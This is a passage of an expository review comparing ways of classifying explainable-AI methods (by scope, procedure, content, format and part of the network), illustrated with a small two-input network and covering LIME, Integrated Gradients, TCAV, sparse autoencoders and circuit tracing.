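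Suppose a bank approves a loan when f is at least 2. For the input (3, 1), a suitable rule is "if x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is at most 1, approve". Its precision is 100%, and it covers one sixteenth of the square. Inputs in a quarter of the square are approved, so the rule accounts for a quarter of all approvals. Users can also tell from the rule, but not from the gradient, which inputs the explanation applies to.

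Sokol and Flach call the intermediate class "cohort" and define a cohort as either a subgroup of the dataset or a subspace of the model's decision space. The two kinds of cohort can give very different explanations. The half of the square where x₁ is larger is a subspace in which the network always behaves the same way, so the average gradient there, (1, −1), is right for every member. But a user might choose a subgroup for reasons unrelated to the network, as a hospital might choose patients over 65. If the subgroup is every input with x₁ of at least 2, x₁ is the larger input for three quarters of it, and the average gradient, (0.5, −0.5), is wrong for every member.

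The members of a cohort may also have little in common. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* credits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni with identifying a scope between local and global, and gives the false positives of a class as an example. A spam filter's false positives might include a wedding invitation and a bank statement, so an explanation of why the filter blocks such messages would cover a cohort of dissimilar inputs.

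Some authors use only two classes, global and local. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) draws on Molnar to argue that an explanation for a subgroup of patients can count as either. It is global if one treats the subgroup as a separate population, and local if one collects the explanations for its individual members. Schwalbe and Finzel count an explanation for a group of inputs as local. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* does the same if the inputs are close together. Having two classes keeps the scheme simple, but a doctor can't tell from the label "local" whether an explanation is about one patient or a group.

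In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar arrange ten forms of explanation for language models from local to global, with a different intermediate category. Five explain a single prediction: scores for input features, adversarial examples, influential training examples, counterfactuals and written explanations. Four explain the model in general: how it relates the words in its vocabulary, a set of representative examples, the linguistic information it uses, and rules. Between these they put class explanations, which summarise the model with regard to one output class. This category contains only explanation by concepts, which they separate because researchers had used it to analyse only one or a few classes at a time.

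A class explanation covers one output for any input, while a cohort explanation covers only a chosen group of inputs. For example, an explanation of what makes a network output "zebra" could involve any image, including photographs of striped sofas that the network misclassifies as zebras, whereas a cohort explanation for zebra photographs would exclude the sofas.

The ten forms also run roughly from the least to the most abstract, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that global explanations are not always more abstract. Their counterexample is a printout of all the model's weights, which is a global explanation at the lowest possible level of abstraction. This would explain the small network quite well, because a reader could work out from its only six weights that the output is the gap. For AlexNet the list would be far too long to be useful.

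### Adding up local explanations

Surveys often say that local explanations can be combined into a global one. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* says so of many local explanations, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* describes a route from local knowledge to an understanding of the model's parts, and from there to the whole. The small network shows that the result depends on how one combines them:

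| Summary over the whole square | Result |
|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0, 0) |
| Average size of the gradient, ignoring signs | (1, 1) |
| Share of inputs where raising x₁ raises the output | 0.5 |
| Best-fitting linear model | Slopes of 0; always predicts 1.33 |
| Average output for each value of x₁ | Falls from 2 to 1, then rises to 2 |
| Clusters of gradients | (1, −1) where x₁ is larger; (−1, 1) where x₂ is larger |

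Someone who saw only the average gradient would conclude that neither input matters, because the positive and negative values cancel out. Averaging the gradients without their signs shows that both inputs matter equally, but not that they work against each other. The linear model is a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs rather than a combination of gradients, but it fails for a similar reason. Increasing x₁ raises the output on one side of the square's diagonal and lowers it on the other, so the best linear fit is flat and predicts the average output everywhere. All three results are calculated correctly, but each preserves a different part of the network's behaviour.

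A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of x₁. It correctly shows that x₁ matters, but its smooth curve doesn't match the network's behaviour for any fixed value of x₂. For example, if x₂ is 1, the output falls to 0 when x₁ reaches 1 and then rises in a straight line. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how the output changes with x₁ for a single input, keeping x₂ at that input's value. Schwalbe and Finzel's text describes partial dependence as global and ICE as its local equivalent, but their summary table marks only ICE as global. The two entries have probably been swapped, so the text is the better guide.

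Another approach is to show the user a few well-chosen local explanations. SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, computes a LIME explanation for every input in a dataset. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, SP-LIME adds up each feature's absolute weights across these explanations to measure its overall importance, and selects a small set of inputs whose explanations include the most important features. In one experiment, people chose between a classifier trained on biased data and one trained on cleaned data. Of those who saw SP-LIME's selection, 89% chose the better classifier, compared with 75% of those who saw randomly selected inputs.

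SP-LIME's selection could still mislead a user about the small network. The explanation at (3, 1) gives a weight to both x₁ and x₂, so it includes every important feature. Adding (1, 3) wouldn't improve the selection by SP-LIME's measure, even though the weights there have the opposite signs. The user might see only inputs where x₁ is larger than x₂ and conclude that raising x₁ always raises the output.

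Clustering the gradients works best here because it keeps the two patterns apart. But the user has to choose the number of clusters, and a real network's gradients may not form such clear groups. Madsen and colleagues also point out that a combined explanation can be no more faithful than the local explanations it combines, and that researchers need to test the selection procedure separately.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* calls going from global to local explanations straightforward, which is true if the global explanation is exact. For example, if a model outputs the gap between its two inputs, that rule is enough to work out the gradient at (3, 1), but the average gradient of (0, 0) is not.

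### Is Integrated Gradients semi-local?

Madsen and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as local, and so do Schwalbe and Finzel. Zhang and colleagues class it as semi-local, together with DeepLIFT and LRP, because these methods explain an input relative to a reference input, or baseline, which users can vary "according to what to explain".

The choice of baseline can change the result. x₁ is always larger on the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the average gradient is (1, −1). Multiplying this by the changes in the two inputs, 3 and 1, gives scores of (3, −1), which add up to 2, the rise in the output.

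With a baseline of (0, 2), the line crosses the diagonal halfway. The gradient is (−1, 1) before that point and (1, −1) after it, so the average is zero and the scores are (0, 0). The scores have to add up to zero because the output is 2 at both ends, but the individual scores can still be nonzero when the outputs are equal. From the baseline (2, 0), where the output is also 2, the scores are (1, −1).

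All of these scores still explain the output at (3, 1). None is meant to hold for (1, 3) or for any group of inputs, so they don't fit Zhang and colleagues' own example of a semi-local explanation. A baseline such as a black image also isn't similar to most inputs.

Zhang and colleagues have a better argument for their label, which is that local explanations usually rely on information at the input itself, such as its gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients collects gradients along a whole line. But by this standard, Shapley values, which start from the average output over all inputs, would be even less local, and Zhang and colleagues class them as local. On the square, the Shapley scores for x₁ and x₂ at (3, 1) are both ⅓, and together they make up the difference between the output of 2 and the average of 1⅓. The score for x₂ is positive even though raising x₂ from 1 would lower the output,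 because the calculation uses inputs from the entire square.

Their reason also doesn't fit all three methods. They say LRP uses a vector of zeros as its reference, so the user has nothing to choose. And they classify counterfactual explanations of images as local, although these compare an image with an edited version that would get a different answer.

"Local" is therefore the better label for Integrated Gradients, provided that anyone who reports the scores also reports the baseline. Reclassifying the three methods would leave five of the eight entries in Zhang and colleagues' semi-local category, and two of those five also appear under other scopes. Only three would be exclusively semi-local: Anchors, the regional version of tree regularisation, and a method that replaces the network with rules for part of the input space.

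### Two meanings of "global"

Zhang and colleagues say that their scale from local to global concerns the input space, but they define a global explanation as one that explains the network "as a whole". These requirements are separate, because an explanation can hold for all inputs while covering only part of the network, or cover the whole network for only some inputs. The difference is easy to miss when a decision tree imitates a network on every input, because the tree is meant to meet both requirements. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* comes close to this distinction when it says that global methods often "lower the bar" and explain a complex model only at the level of its modules.

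The two meanings give different answers for four kinds of explanation that surveys may call global:

| Explanation | Which inputs does it cover? | How much of the network does it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| What one neuron responds to | All, if the description is accurate | One neuron |
| TCAV score | Examples of one class | The effect of one layer on one output |
| SpRAy (clustered attributions) | Those in the dataset | The whole path from input to output, without the internal steps |
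| Circuit found on one task's prompts | Prompts for that task | A few components |

In the small network, the first hidden neuron is active whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, and its activation equals the difference. This description is correct for every input, but it doesn't explain the network's output on the half of the square where x₂ is larger. At (1, 3), for example, the neuron's activation is 0 while the network's output is 2. Zhang and colleagues would still class the description as global, although they also say that explanations of neurons cover a "subpart" of the network.

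Madsen and colleagues do the same with a method that describes a single neuron in a language model by a logical rule about the words in a sentence. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much the neuron affects the output. The rule may also describe the neuron poorly for some inputs. Like network dissection, the method measures overlap, here between the sentences where the rule is true and those where the neuron is active. Suppose a rule is true of 30 sentences, the neuron is active on 40, and 20 are in both groups. Then 50 sentences are in at least one group, and the score is 20/50, or 0.4. If no other rule scores higher, this one becomes the neuron's "global" explanation, even though it is false for half of the sentences that activate the neuron.

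Schwalbe and Finzel largely avoid the confusion by separating where an explanation is valid from what it explains. An explanation can be valid near certain inputs or for all inputs, and it can explain the model's processing or its inner representation (a unit, a vector or a layer). This lets them describe network dissection as a global explanation of a unit.

TCAV is harder to defend as global. Zhang and colleagues call it global because it shows how a concept affects the output in general, and Schwalbe and Finzel's table also lists it as global. But the score for the effect of stripes on the zebra class comes only from zebra photographs, and the user has to choose a layer. Madsen and colleagues' class-level category describes this better. The TCAV score is also only one way to summarize these effects, as the fraction of photographs in which the concept raises the class score. If stripes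 raised the zebra score in half the photographs and lowered it in the other half, the result would be 0.5, and researchers would discard the concept even though it affected the score of every photograph.

SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) makes LRP heatmaps for many inputs and groups similar ones, so that researchers can look for distinct strategies the network uses. Schwalbe and Finzel describe it as a way to get from local to global explanations. Zhang and colleagues say it can provide either semi-local or global explanations. Their description is more precise, because each cluster explains the network's behaviour on one group of inputs, and only the full set of clusters describes its behaviour across the dataset. Even the full set can miss a strategy that the network uses only on rare inputs, if the dataset contains none of them. Any error in the LRP heatmaps also carries over to the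 clusters.

A circuit is a small group of connected components that together carry out a task. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* classes mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies circuits, as global, and defines global explanations as describing a mechanism for "the entire data distribution". Researchers might find a circuit by prompting a language model to pick the earlier of two dates. Their evidence would be limited to those prompts and those components, so the explanation would not be global, whether that means covering all inputs or the whole model. The same components may do something else when the model translates a poem, and other components may carry out the date task when the question is worded differently.

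Madsen and colleagues' main example of a concept explanation, a study by Vig and colleagues, has similar limits. Vig and colleagues gave a small version of the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then ran the prompt with "man" in place of "nurse", and copied the activation of one attention head (a component that selects information from other words) from that run into the original one. If this raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.2 to 0.3, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. Averaging the effect over many prompts shows which heads contribute most to gender bias, but only for occupations and these pronouns.

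The definition in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* works better for a model trained for one task. If a network only classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a large and varied sample of reviews covers nearly the entire data distribution, and a mechanism that explains the network's behaviour on all of them could reasonably count as global over its inputs. A general language model receives many kinds of requests, so the prompts for one task are only a cohort of its inputs.

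## Classifying by what is produced or by how it is computed

Besides scope, which is the range of inputs an explanation covers, surveys classify methods with labels such as "perturbation-based", "feature importance" and "visual". They often put these labels in a single list, although each belongs to a different axis. "Perturbation-based" describes the procedure, which is how a method gets its result, for instance by changing inputs, using gradients or fitting a surrogate. "Feature importance" describes the content, which is what the result consists of, such as feature scores, a rule, examples or a simpler model. "Visual" describes the format, which is how the user receives the result, as numbers, text or an image.

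The small network whose output is the gap between x₁ and x₂ shows that what a method produces is separate from how it computes it. Suppose again that a bank approves a loan when the output is at least 2. An applicant with the inputs (2, 1) gets an output of 1, so the bank refuses the loan. Three procedures give the same scores for this applicant, 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The first computes the gradient. The second raises each input separately by 0.1 and divides the change in the output by 0.1. The third fits a linear model to the outputs of nearby inputs and uses its weights as the scores, which match the other two as long as x₁ is larger than x₂ in all of those inputs.

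A single procedure can also produce different content. Changing the inputs and running the network again could produce the scores, a counterfactual ("if x₁ had been 3, the bank would have approved the loan") or a rule ("if both inputs are between 1 and 2, refuse"). The format can vary too, since the user could see the scores as two numbers or as two bars on a chart.

| Method | Procedure | Content | Usual format |
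|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Changes the input, then fits a linear model | Feature scores | Weighted words, bars or highlighted image regions |
| Gradient saliency | Calculates a gradient | Feature scores | Image |
| Anchors | Changes the input and searches for sufficient conditions | A rule | Text |
| TREPAN | Queries the network, then fits a tree | A simpler model | Diagram or list of rules |
| Influence functions | Use gradients to estimate the effect of removing training examples | Training examples | Same as the data |

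### Procedure

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) sorts methods mainly by how they compute explanations. It distinguishes methods that fit a surrogate model, methods that test the model's response to local changes, methods that propagate the prediction back through the model's structure, and "meta-explanations", which analyse other explanations.

The broad group based on local changes includes gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change, and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output responds. It also includes methods that search for the best change, and two of these show that almost the same search can explain different things. Meaningful perturbation explains a prediction by looking for the smallest change to an image that makes the class score low, which reveals the part of that image the prediction depended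 on. Activation maximisation explains a class by starting with a grey image and looking for the smallest change that makes the score high, which produces a picture of what the model associates with the class.

Many methods have several steps, so their place on this axis depends on which step a survey emphasises. LIME changes the input before it fits its linear model, so it could belong to either of the first two groups. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many points near the input. Samek and Müller discuss it alongside LIME because both sample the input's neighbourhood, but add that it also counts as a gradient method. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) instead groups surrogates with perturbation, and gradients with propagation. This grouping is better for estimating computing time, because surrogate and perturbation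 methods run the model many times, while gradient and propagation methods need only backward passes, which also give scores for hidden neurons. According to Samek and Müller, LIME needs several minutes to explain one prediction by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, whereas LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

Propagation and gradient methods can give the same scores. In the version of LRP for which Zhang and colleagues give a formula, an input's score is its value multiplied by a modified gradient. The modification replaces the slope of relu at z, the total that a neuron receives, with relu(z)/z. Both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network that uses only relu, this version of LRP therefore gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient. For the loan applicant, both give (2, −1). *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021)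 likewise notes that propagation methods reduce to gradient methods for certain settings. Samek and Müller say that LRP avoids the erratic behaviour of gradients in deep networks because it doesn't rely on them, but this can be true only of versions with other propagation rules.

The meta-explanation group also mixes procedure with content. SpRAy belongs there because it clusters existing heatmaps. Network dissection and TCAV don't work on existing explanations, but Samek and Müller include them because both methods describe a model in terms of human concepts.

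### Content

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, divide methods for complex models by the content of their explanations into feature importance methods and example-based methods. Example-based methods explain a model with particular inputs, such as influential training examples. They include counterfactuals because a counterfactual describes another input that would get a different prediction, such as the same patient with a different treatment.

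McDermid and colleagues classify by procedure only at the next level, where they divide feature importance methods into perturbation-based and gradient-based ones. This order suits their audience of regulators and safety engineers, who must decide what they need to know before they can compare methods. Procedure still matters to these readers because perturbation methods can be very slow when a model has many features.

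The main example from McDermid and colleagues shows what feature scores can add to a test of accuracy. They trained two networks to predict whether a patient in intensive care would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, which gave little reason to prefer either. In one network, the DeepLIFT scores for age, gender and ethnicity were all near zero, while in the other, age and gender scored higher. A regulator could investigate this difference, although McDermid and colleagues warn that a model can still be biased when it doesn't use such characteristics. A few similar patients from the training data would have been a poor substitute for the scores, because they wouldn't show which of their shared features the network used.

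These two classes have no obvious place for rules or simpler models. McDermid and colleagues class LIME by the scores it returns, which is reasonable because the user reads the linear model's weights. This wouldn't work for some related methods. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (2021) describes LIMEtree, which follows a similar approach but fits a regression tree that the user can read directly, and Anchors, which replaces the surrogate model with rules.

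The label "surrogate" is ambiguous because fitting a surrogate is a procedure, while the surrogate itself is the result. Speith counts surrogates as results, because a method can build one either by changing inputs or by using the model's structure. But a surrogate can also be an intermediate step. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear model to estimate Shapley values, and a user may need only those values.

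### Format

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles and sorted methods into five formats: numerical, rules, textual, visual and mixed. Their claim that no earlier classification had considered format is too strong, since Lipton (2016) and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) had both listed text explanations and visualisations. But those lists mixed formats with other kinds of category, whereas Vilone and Longo treat format as a separate dimension.

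A separate axis makes sense because people may need the same content in different formats. McDermid and colleagues show their DeepLIFT scores as a bar chart. A statistician might prefer a table of the same scores, and a nurse a sentence naming the three most important features. Speith points out that text takes time to read, so it may not suit someone who has to decide quickly.

Rules are content rather than a format. "If both inputs are between 1 and 2, refuse" is the same rule whether someone writes it in symbols, reads it aloud or draws it as a path through a tree. Vilone and Longo call rules a logical format that is more structured than text or images, but that structure is in the conditions and how they combine, and a drawing can show both.

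The "mixed" category is more problematic. Vilone and Longo introduce it for methods that combine formats, such as an image with a caption. They also use it for explanations by example, although these vary in format with the data rather than combine formats. For example, a similar patient may be shown as a row of numbers and a similar bird as a photograph. They put LIME in the mixed category and SHAP in the numerical one, although both return feature scores.

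The scheme also puts methods with the same purpose in different categories. Feature Tweaking calculates how much to change an input's values so that a group of decision trees will assign it to another class, and Vilone and Longo list it as numerical. They put DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals, in the mixed category. Someone who wanted to know how a rejected applicant could get a loan would have to search both categories.

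### Explanations and the methods that produce them

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods partly by "explanator", and Zhang and colleagues object that this mixes explanations with the methods that produce them. The list of explanators includes decision trees, rules and saliency masks, which a user can look at, alongside sensitivity analysis and activation maximisation, which are procedures a researcher carries out. Sensitivity analysis of an image classifier can produce a saliency mask, so one method could have two labels.

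This criticism is right, and it also applies to later work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) lists example-based, perturbation-based and gradient-based explanations as separate kinds, and puts counterfactuals under example-based. But a method that finds a counterfactual by changing inputs is also perturbation-based. *HEX* (2022) describes its own method as prototypical, counterfactual and perturbation-based. These labels are compatible because the first two describe the explanation's content and the third describes how it is computed.

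Schwalbe and Finzel similarly combine labels, calling LIME and SHAP heatmapping methods that are perturbation-based, model-agnostic and local. Each label describes a different property, so all four can apply to the same method. "Heatmapping" is the least reliable label, since neither method has to present its scores as a heatmap.

Zhang and colleagues replace the explanators with four types of explanation: rules, hidden semantics, attribution and examples. They treat decision trees and rule sets as one type because anyone can rewrite a tree as a set of rules. Their list mixes the form of an explanation with its subject, a fault much like the one they find in Guidotti and colleagues' survey. Rules, attribution and examples are forms of explanation, but hidden semantics, the meaning of a neuron or layer, is what a researcher is trying to explain. The researcher could explain a neuron with a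 rule, with scores for input features or with images that activate it.

### Ranking the types by explanatory power

Zhang and colleagues rank rules first and examples last because rules are the most explicit type. Samek and Müller give some support to this view. They warn that interpreting a heatmap can be difficult and lead to errors, and that a heatmap doesn't show how features work together. If it highlights a horse and its rider, for example, the user can't tell whether the prediction requires both or either one would be enough. A rule has to specify "and" or "or". A rule is also easier to refute, because a single input that meets its conditions but gets a different prediction shows that the rule has exceptions.

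Length can cancel out these advantages. Suppose a network approves an application when at least 10 of 20 conditions hold. Simple if-then rules would need one rule for each possible set of 10 conditions, or 184,756 rules in total. The rules are completely explicit, but a chart showing that all 20 conditions matter equally would be more useful to most people, even though it leaves out the threshold.

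Zhang and colleagues describe another kind of rule, "if M of these N expressions are true", that solves this problem. It reduces the whole set to one line that is shorter and more informative than the chart. So how useful rules are depends on whether they can express the network's behaviour briefly. Zhang and colleagues recognise that length matters, but they treat it as affecting how efficiently people can interpret an explanation, which they consider separate from its explanatory power.

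Rules also need terms people understand. Samek and Müller report that the winning entry in an image recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright watermark, which the organisers and participants had overlooked for years. A heatmap can reveal this kind of mistake from a single test image. A rule about the values of individual pixels would be more explicit, but hardly anyone would recognise a watermark in it. Someone has to see the watermark before they can write the useful rule, "if there is a copyright tag, answer 'horse'".

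The ranking also depends on how one classifies the explanation. Zhang and colleagues group counterfactuals with rules, which they rank highest, while McDermid and colleagues class them as examples, which Zhang and colleagues rank lowest. The statement that a loan applicant needed an income of £45,000 is equally informative under either label.

Researchers could test the ranking by showing people rules, scores or examples and asking them to predict the network's output on new inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion of evaluation that interpretability "can hardly be compared between different types of explanations", which is hard to reconcile with ranking them.

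Other surveys suggest that the best type of explanation depends on the user. According to earlier work cited by Vilone and Longo, developers find rules useful, while the public prefers a story about the features that contributed most. Speith expects people with little technical knowledge to understand examples and feature scores quickly, and thinks surrogate models are better for people with a solid background in machine learning. For laypeople, this nearly reverses the ranking. Speith cites psychological research on how people relate new information to familiar examples, which is only indirect evidence about explanations of neural networks. A direct comparison between users who saw different types would be more convincing.

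### LIME and the four-part list

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues place simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side as kinds of post hoc technique. Speith finds roughly the same four categories in 2021 surveys by Minh and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis. He also points out that LIME fits all four:

| Category | Why LIME fits | Axis |
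|---|---|---|
| Simplification | It imitates the network with a linear model | Procedure, or content if the user reads the model |
| Feature relevance | It returns a score for each feature | Content |
| Visual explanation | It can show the scores as bars or highlighted regions | Format |
| Local explanation | It explains one prediction | Scope |

Other methods besides LIME fit several categories. Gradient saliency fits three, since it produces a picture of feature scores for one input. Speith reports that the versions of the list by Angelov and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis allow visual and local explanations only among model-agnostic methods. Gradient saliency is a counterexample, because it is both visual and local but needs the model's gradients.

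Overlapping categories make it hard to draw conclusions from the number of methods in each. Suppose a survey covers 60 local methods and 50 visual ones, and 30 methods are both. If each method gets only one label, the survey could report anywhere from 20 to 50 visual methods, depending on how its authors label those 30. A low number might then reflect how methods were labeled rather than a lack of research.

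According to Speith, Minh and colleagues acknowledge that some methods belong to several categories. Readers therefore learn that the categories overlap, but not that they are based on different criteria.

The list is still useful as an introduction. Speith recommends taxonomies of this kind to newcomers because they bring together the most important distinctions and the surveys that use them cover many methods. The four categories would also work well as search tags if each method had every tag that applied to it. A doctor who wanted a picture explaining one patient's diagnosis could then search for methods tagged both visual and local, and find LIME and gradient saliency.

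## Classifying by the part of the network explained

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they help to explain: its weights, individual neurons, subnetworks or latent representations, which are the activations of a whole layer. They then separate intrinsic from post hoc methods within each part. This classification links each method to a part of the network that an engineer might repair, which labels such as post hoc, local and gradient-based don't do. Gilpin and colleagues had already distinguished layers, units and directions, but only for explanations of representation.

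The small network that outputs the gap between x₁ and x₂ has all four parts. Its weights are six numbers, each 1 or −1, and its neurons are the two hidden units. Wherever x₁ is larger, only the first hidden neuron and its three weights affect the output, so they form a subnetwork for that half of the square. The hidden representation of an input is the pair of hidden-unit activations, which is (2, 0) for the input (3, 1).

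| Part | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masks | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Responses to a dataset, synthetic inputs, switching neurons off, gradients | Polysemantic neurons, frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparse weights, modular designs | Dividing a network into modules, circuit analysis | No separate heading |
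| Representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing, comparing networks | No separate heading |

The representations group also includes analysis of attention and of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads). This analysis can be intrinsic or post hoc.

To find the weights that matter for dogs, a researcher can train a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while the network still recognises dogs. In the small network, a mask for inputs with a larger x₁ could switch off three of the six weights. Explaining individual weights can mislead because many are "frivolous". Researchers can often remove most of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance, so an explanation of one weight may describe something that has little effect on what the network does.

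Researchers can study a neuron's responses to a dataset, as network dissection does, or construct an artificial input that activates it strongly. Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that natural examples can help people predict a neuron's responses better than artificial ones. Researchers can also switch the neuron off to test whether it affects the output. A neuron is harder to interpret when it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs and lorries. Calling such a neuron a dog detector would be incomplete, and an attacker might exploit the fact that it responds to both.

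Neurons can be frivolous in two ways. A prunable neuron can be deleted with no other changes, while a redundant one can be removed if the other weights are adjusted. Suppose a designer replaces the first hidden neuron of the small network with two identical copies and gives each half the original output weight. The network still computes the gap. Switching off one copy at (3, 1) lowers the output from 2 to 1, so an observer may conclude that the neuron is essential. But the designer could delete it and double the other copy's output weight.

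Räuker and colleagues give hazards separate headings only under weights and neurons, but they also warn about methods for larger parts. Attempts to divide trained networks into modules have had very limited success. A probe may be too simple to find information that a representation contains. A single direction in a representation can correspond to unrelated concepts, depending on the size of the activation. The hazards of small parts also affect large ones, since a circuit may contain polysemantic or redundant neurons.

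### Why the part comes first

Räuker and colleagues choose this order because they think how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a specific goal than whether it operates during or after training. For example, an engineer who wants a language model to stop repeating a false claim needs to find the components that store the claim before she can edit them.

However, if she can't retrain the model, classifying by timing first lets her immediately rule out 7 of the taxonomy's 18 families of methods, whichever part of the network they explain. Classifying by part first makes more sense for someone who can still retrain. The argument also equates what a method explains with how it works, but the four post hoc approaches to neurons work quite differently from one another, and the same technique of switching something off can be used on weights, neurons and subnetworks.

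Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their order separates related methods. Continual learning appears under both weights and neurons, and many methods for subnetworks are variations on methods for weights or neurons. For example, a weight mask identifies important weights, which also form a subnetwork. The second division separates related methods too. Disentanglement trains a network so that individual neurons stand for concepts, and concept vectors address the same problem post hoc.

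Separating related methods can also hide conflicting results. In their section on neurons, Räuker and colleagues report a study in which the neurons left after compression were more interpretable. In their section on subnetworks, they report another in which pruning did not make individual neurons more interpretable. The results may be compatible, since the first section discusses removing neurons and the second removing weights. But someone who read only one section would get a misleading idea of whether smaller networks are easier to understand.

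### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders widely on language models after Räuker and colleagues wrote their survey. Much of the motivation comes from the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as one explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. "Feature" here means something the network represents internally, not an input variable as in earlier sections.

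Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three features as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the two activations identify it. If all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel out and both activations are zero, just as if no feature were present. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. No single neuron tells a researcher which feature is present, but a sparse autoencoder with three dictionary entries could in principle recover all three directions. Its training minimises

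reconstruction error + λ × total activation of the entries,

so a larger λ makes it describe each input with fewer active entries.

Sparse autoencoders fit the taxonomy fairly well. A sparse autoencoder applied to a frozen model is a post hoc method for representations, and it is closest to concept vectors. Most concept-vector methods start with a concept and look for its direction, while an autoencoder finds the directions first and people then interpret them. Räuker and colleagues already include one method that works in this order. They also mention evidence that networks learn a larger number of useful concepts than a layer has independent directions, which is the problem that sparse autoencoders address. The word "sparsity" is most likely to cause confusion, because in the taxonomy it refers to networks with few weights rather than representations with few active entries.

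Circuits are harder to classify. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a model reads "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" and treats "D", "urs" and "ley" as separate tokens. At "urs", one attention head records that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", another head uses this record to find "urs" and makes it a more likely continuation. The two heads form a subnetwork, but they work by attention between tokens, which Räuker and colleagues discuss under representations. Their survey cross-references the sections on subnetworks and representations.

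Circuit tracing can also use features as the components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse feature circuits, graphs of the autoencoder features that contribute to a prediction. Each feature is a direction that may involve every neuron in a layer, so the circuit need not correspond to a small set of neurons and weights. Sparse feature circuits belong under subnetworks because they describe how components interact, and also under representations because the components are directions.

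The graph also depends on an additional network. Some researchers replace parts of the language model with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate what a component does to its input. The resulting graph describes the replacement, and it explains the original only if both compute the answer in the same way. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Ferrando and colleagues report that reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations in one study, and that in another they changed a model's predictions much more than random noise did. Sparse feature circuits therefore include the errors as separate nodes, which shows how much of the calculation the features leave unexplained.

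Surveys would handle these cases better if they asked two questions instead of using one list of parts. The first is what the basic unit is (a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a direction), and the second is whether the method describes single units or how they interact. A 2026 review by Mueller and colleagues comes close to this approach. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the review as sorting work by the units that carry a causal effect and by the procedures researchers use to find them.

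Some of Räuker and colleagues' comments on circuits are also out of date. They wrote that many successes involved toy models and intensive work by experts, and they called for automation. Researchers have since automated parts of the search for circuits. One algorithm removes connections one at a time and checks the output, so testing 10,000 connections takes about 10,000 runs. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates every connection's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on a linear approximation and can miss important ones.

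### How later reviews divide the field

Bereska and Gavves arrange interpretability methods "from the outside in". Behavioural methods examine how outputs depend on inputs, and attributional methods use gradients to trace a prediction to parts of the input. Concept-based methods probe representations for high-level concepts, and mechanistic methods work up from small components to explain how the network computes its output. Only the last two mainly concern the network's internals, so this scheme covers methods that Räuker and colleagues exclude.

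The categories mix several criteria. LIME and Integrated Gradients both score the features of one input, but Bereska and Gavves cite LIME as behavioural, because it needs only the model's outputs, and call Integrated Gradients attributional. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same four names but puts both methods under input attribution. Its behavioural methods are mainly tests such as benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. Unlike LIME, such a test may only measure how often the model succeeds, without explaining any prediction.

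Within mechanistic interpretability, Bereska and Gavves use axes instead:

- **Causal nature:** does the researcher only observe the network, or also intervene in it?
- **Learning phase:** does the method work during training or afterwards?
- **Locality:** does it study a single neuron, the whole model or something in between?
- **Comprehensiveness:** does it explain part of the model's behaviour or all of it?

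When methods are classified by the part of the network they explain, "local" refers to the network rather than to the inputs, as it does in most XAI surveys. Feature visualisation, for example, produces accounts of what a neuron responds to. Zhang and colleagues call such accounts global, while Bereska and Gavves class feature visualisation as local.

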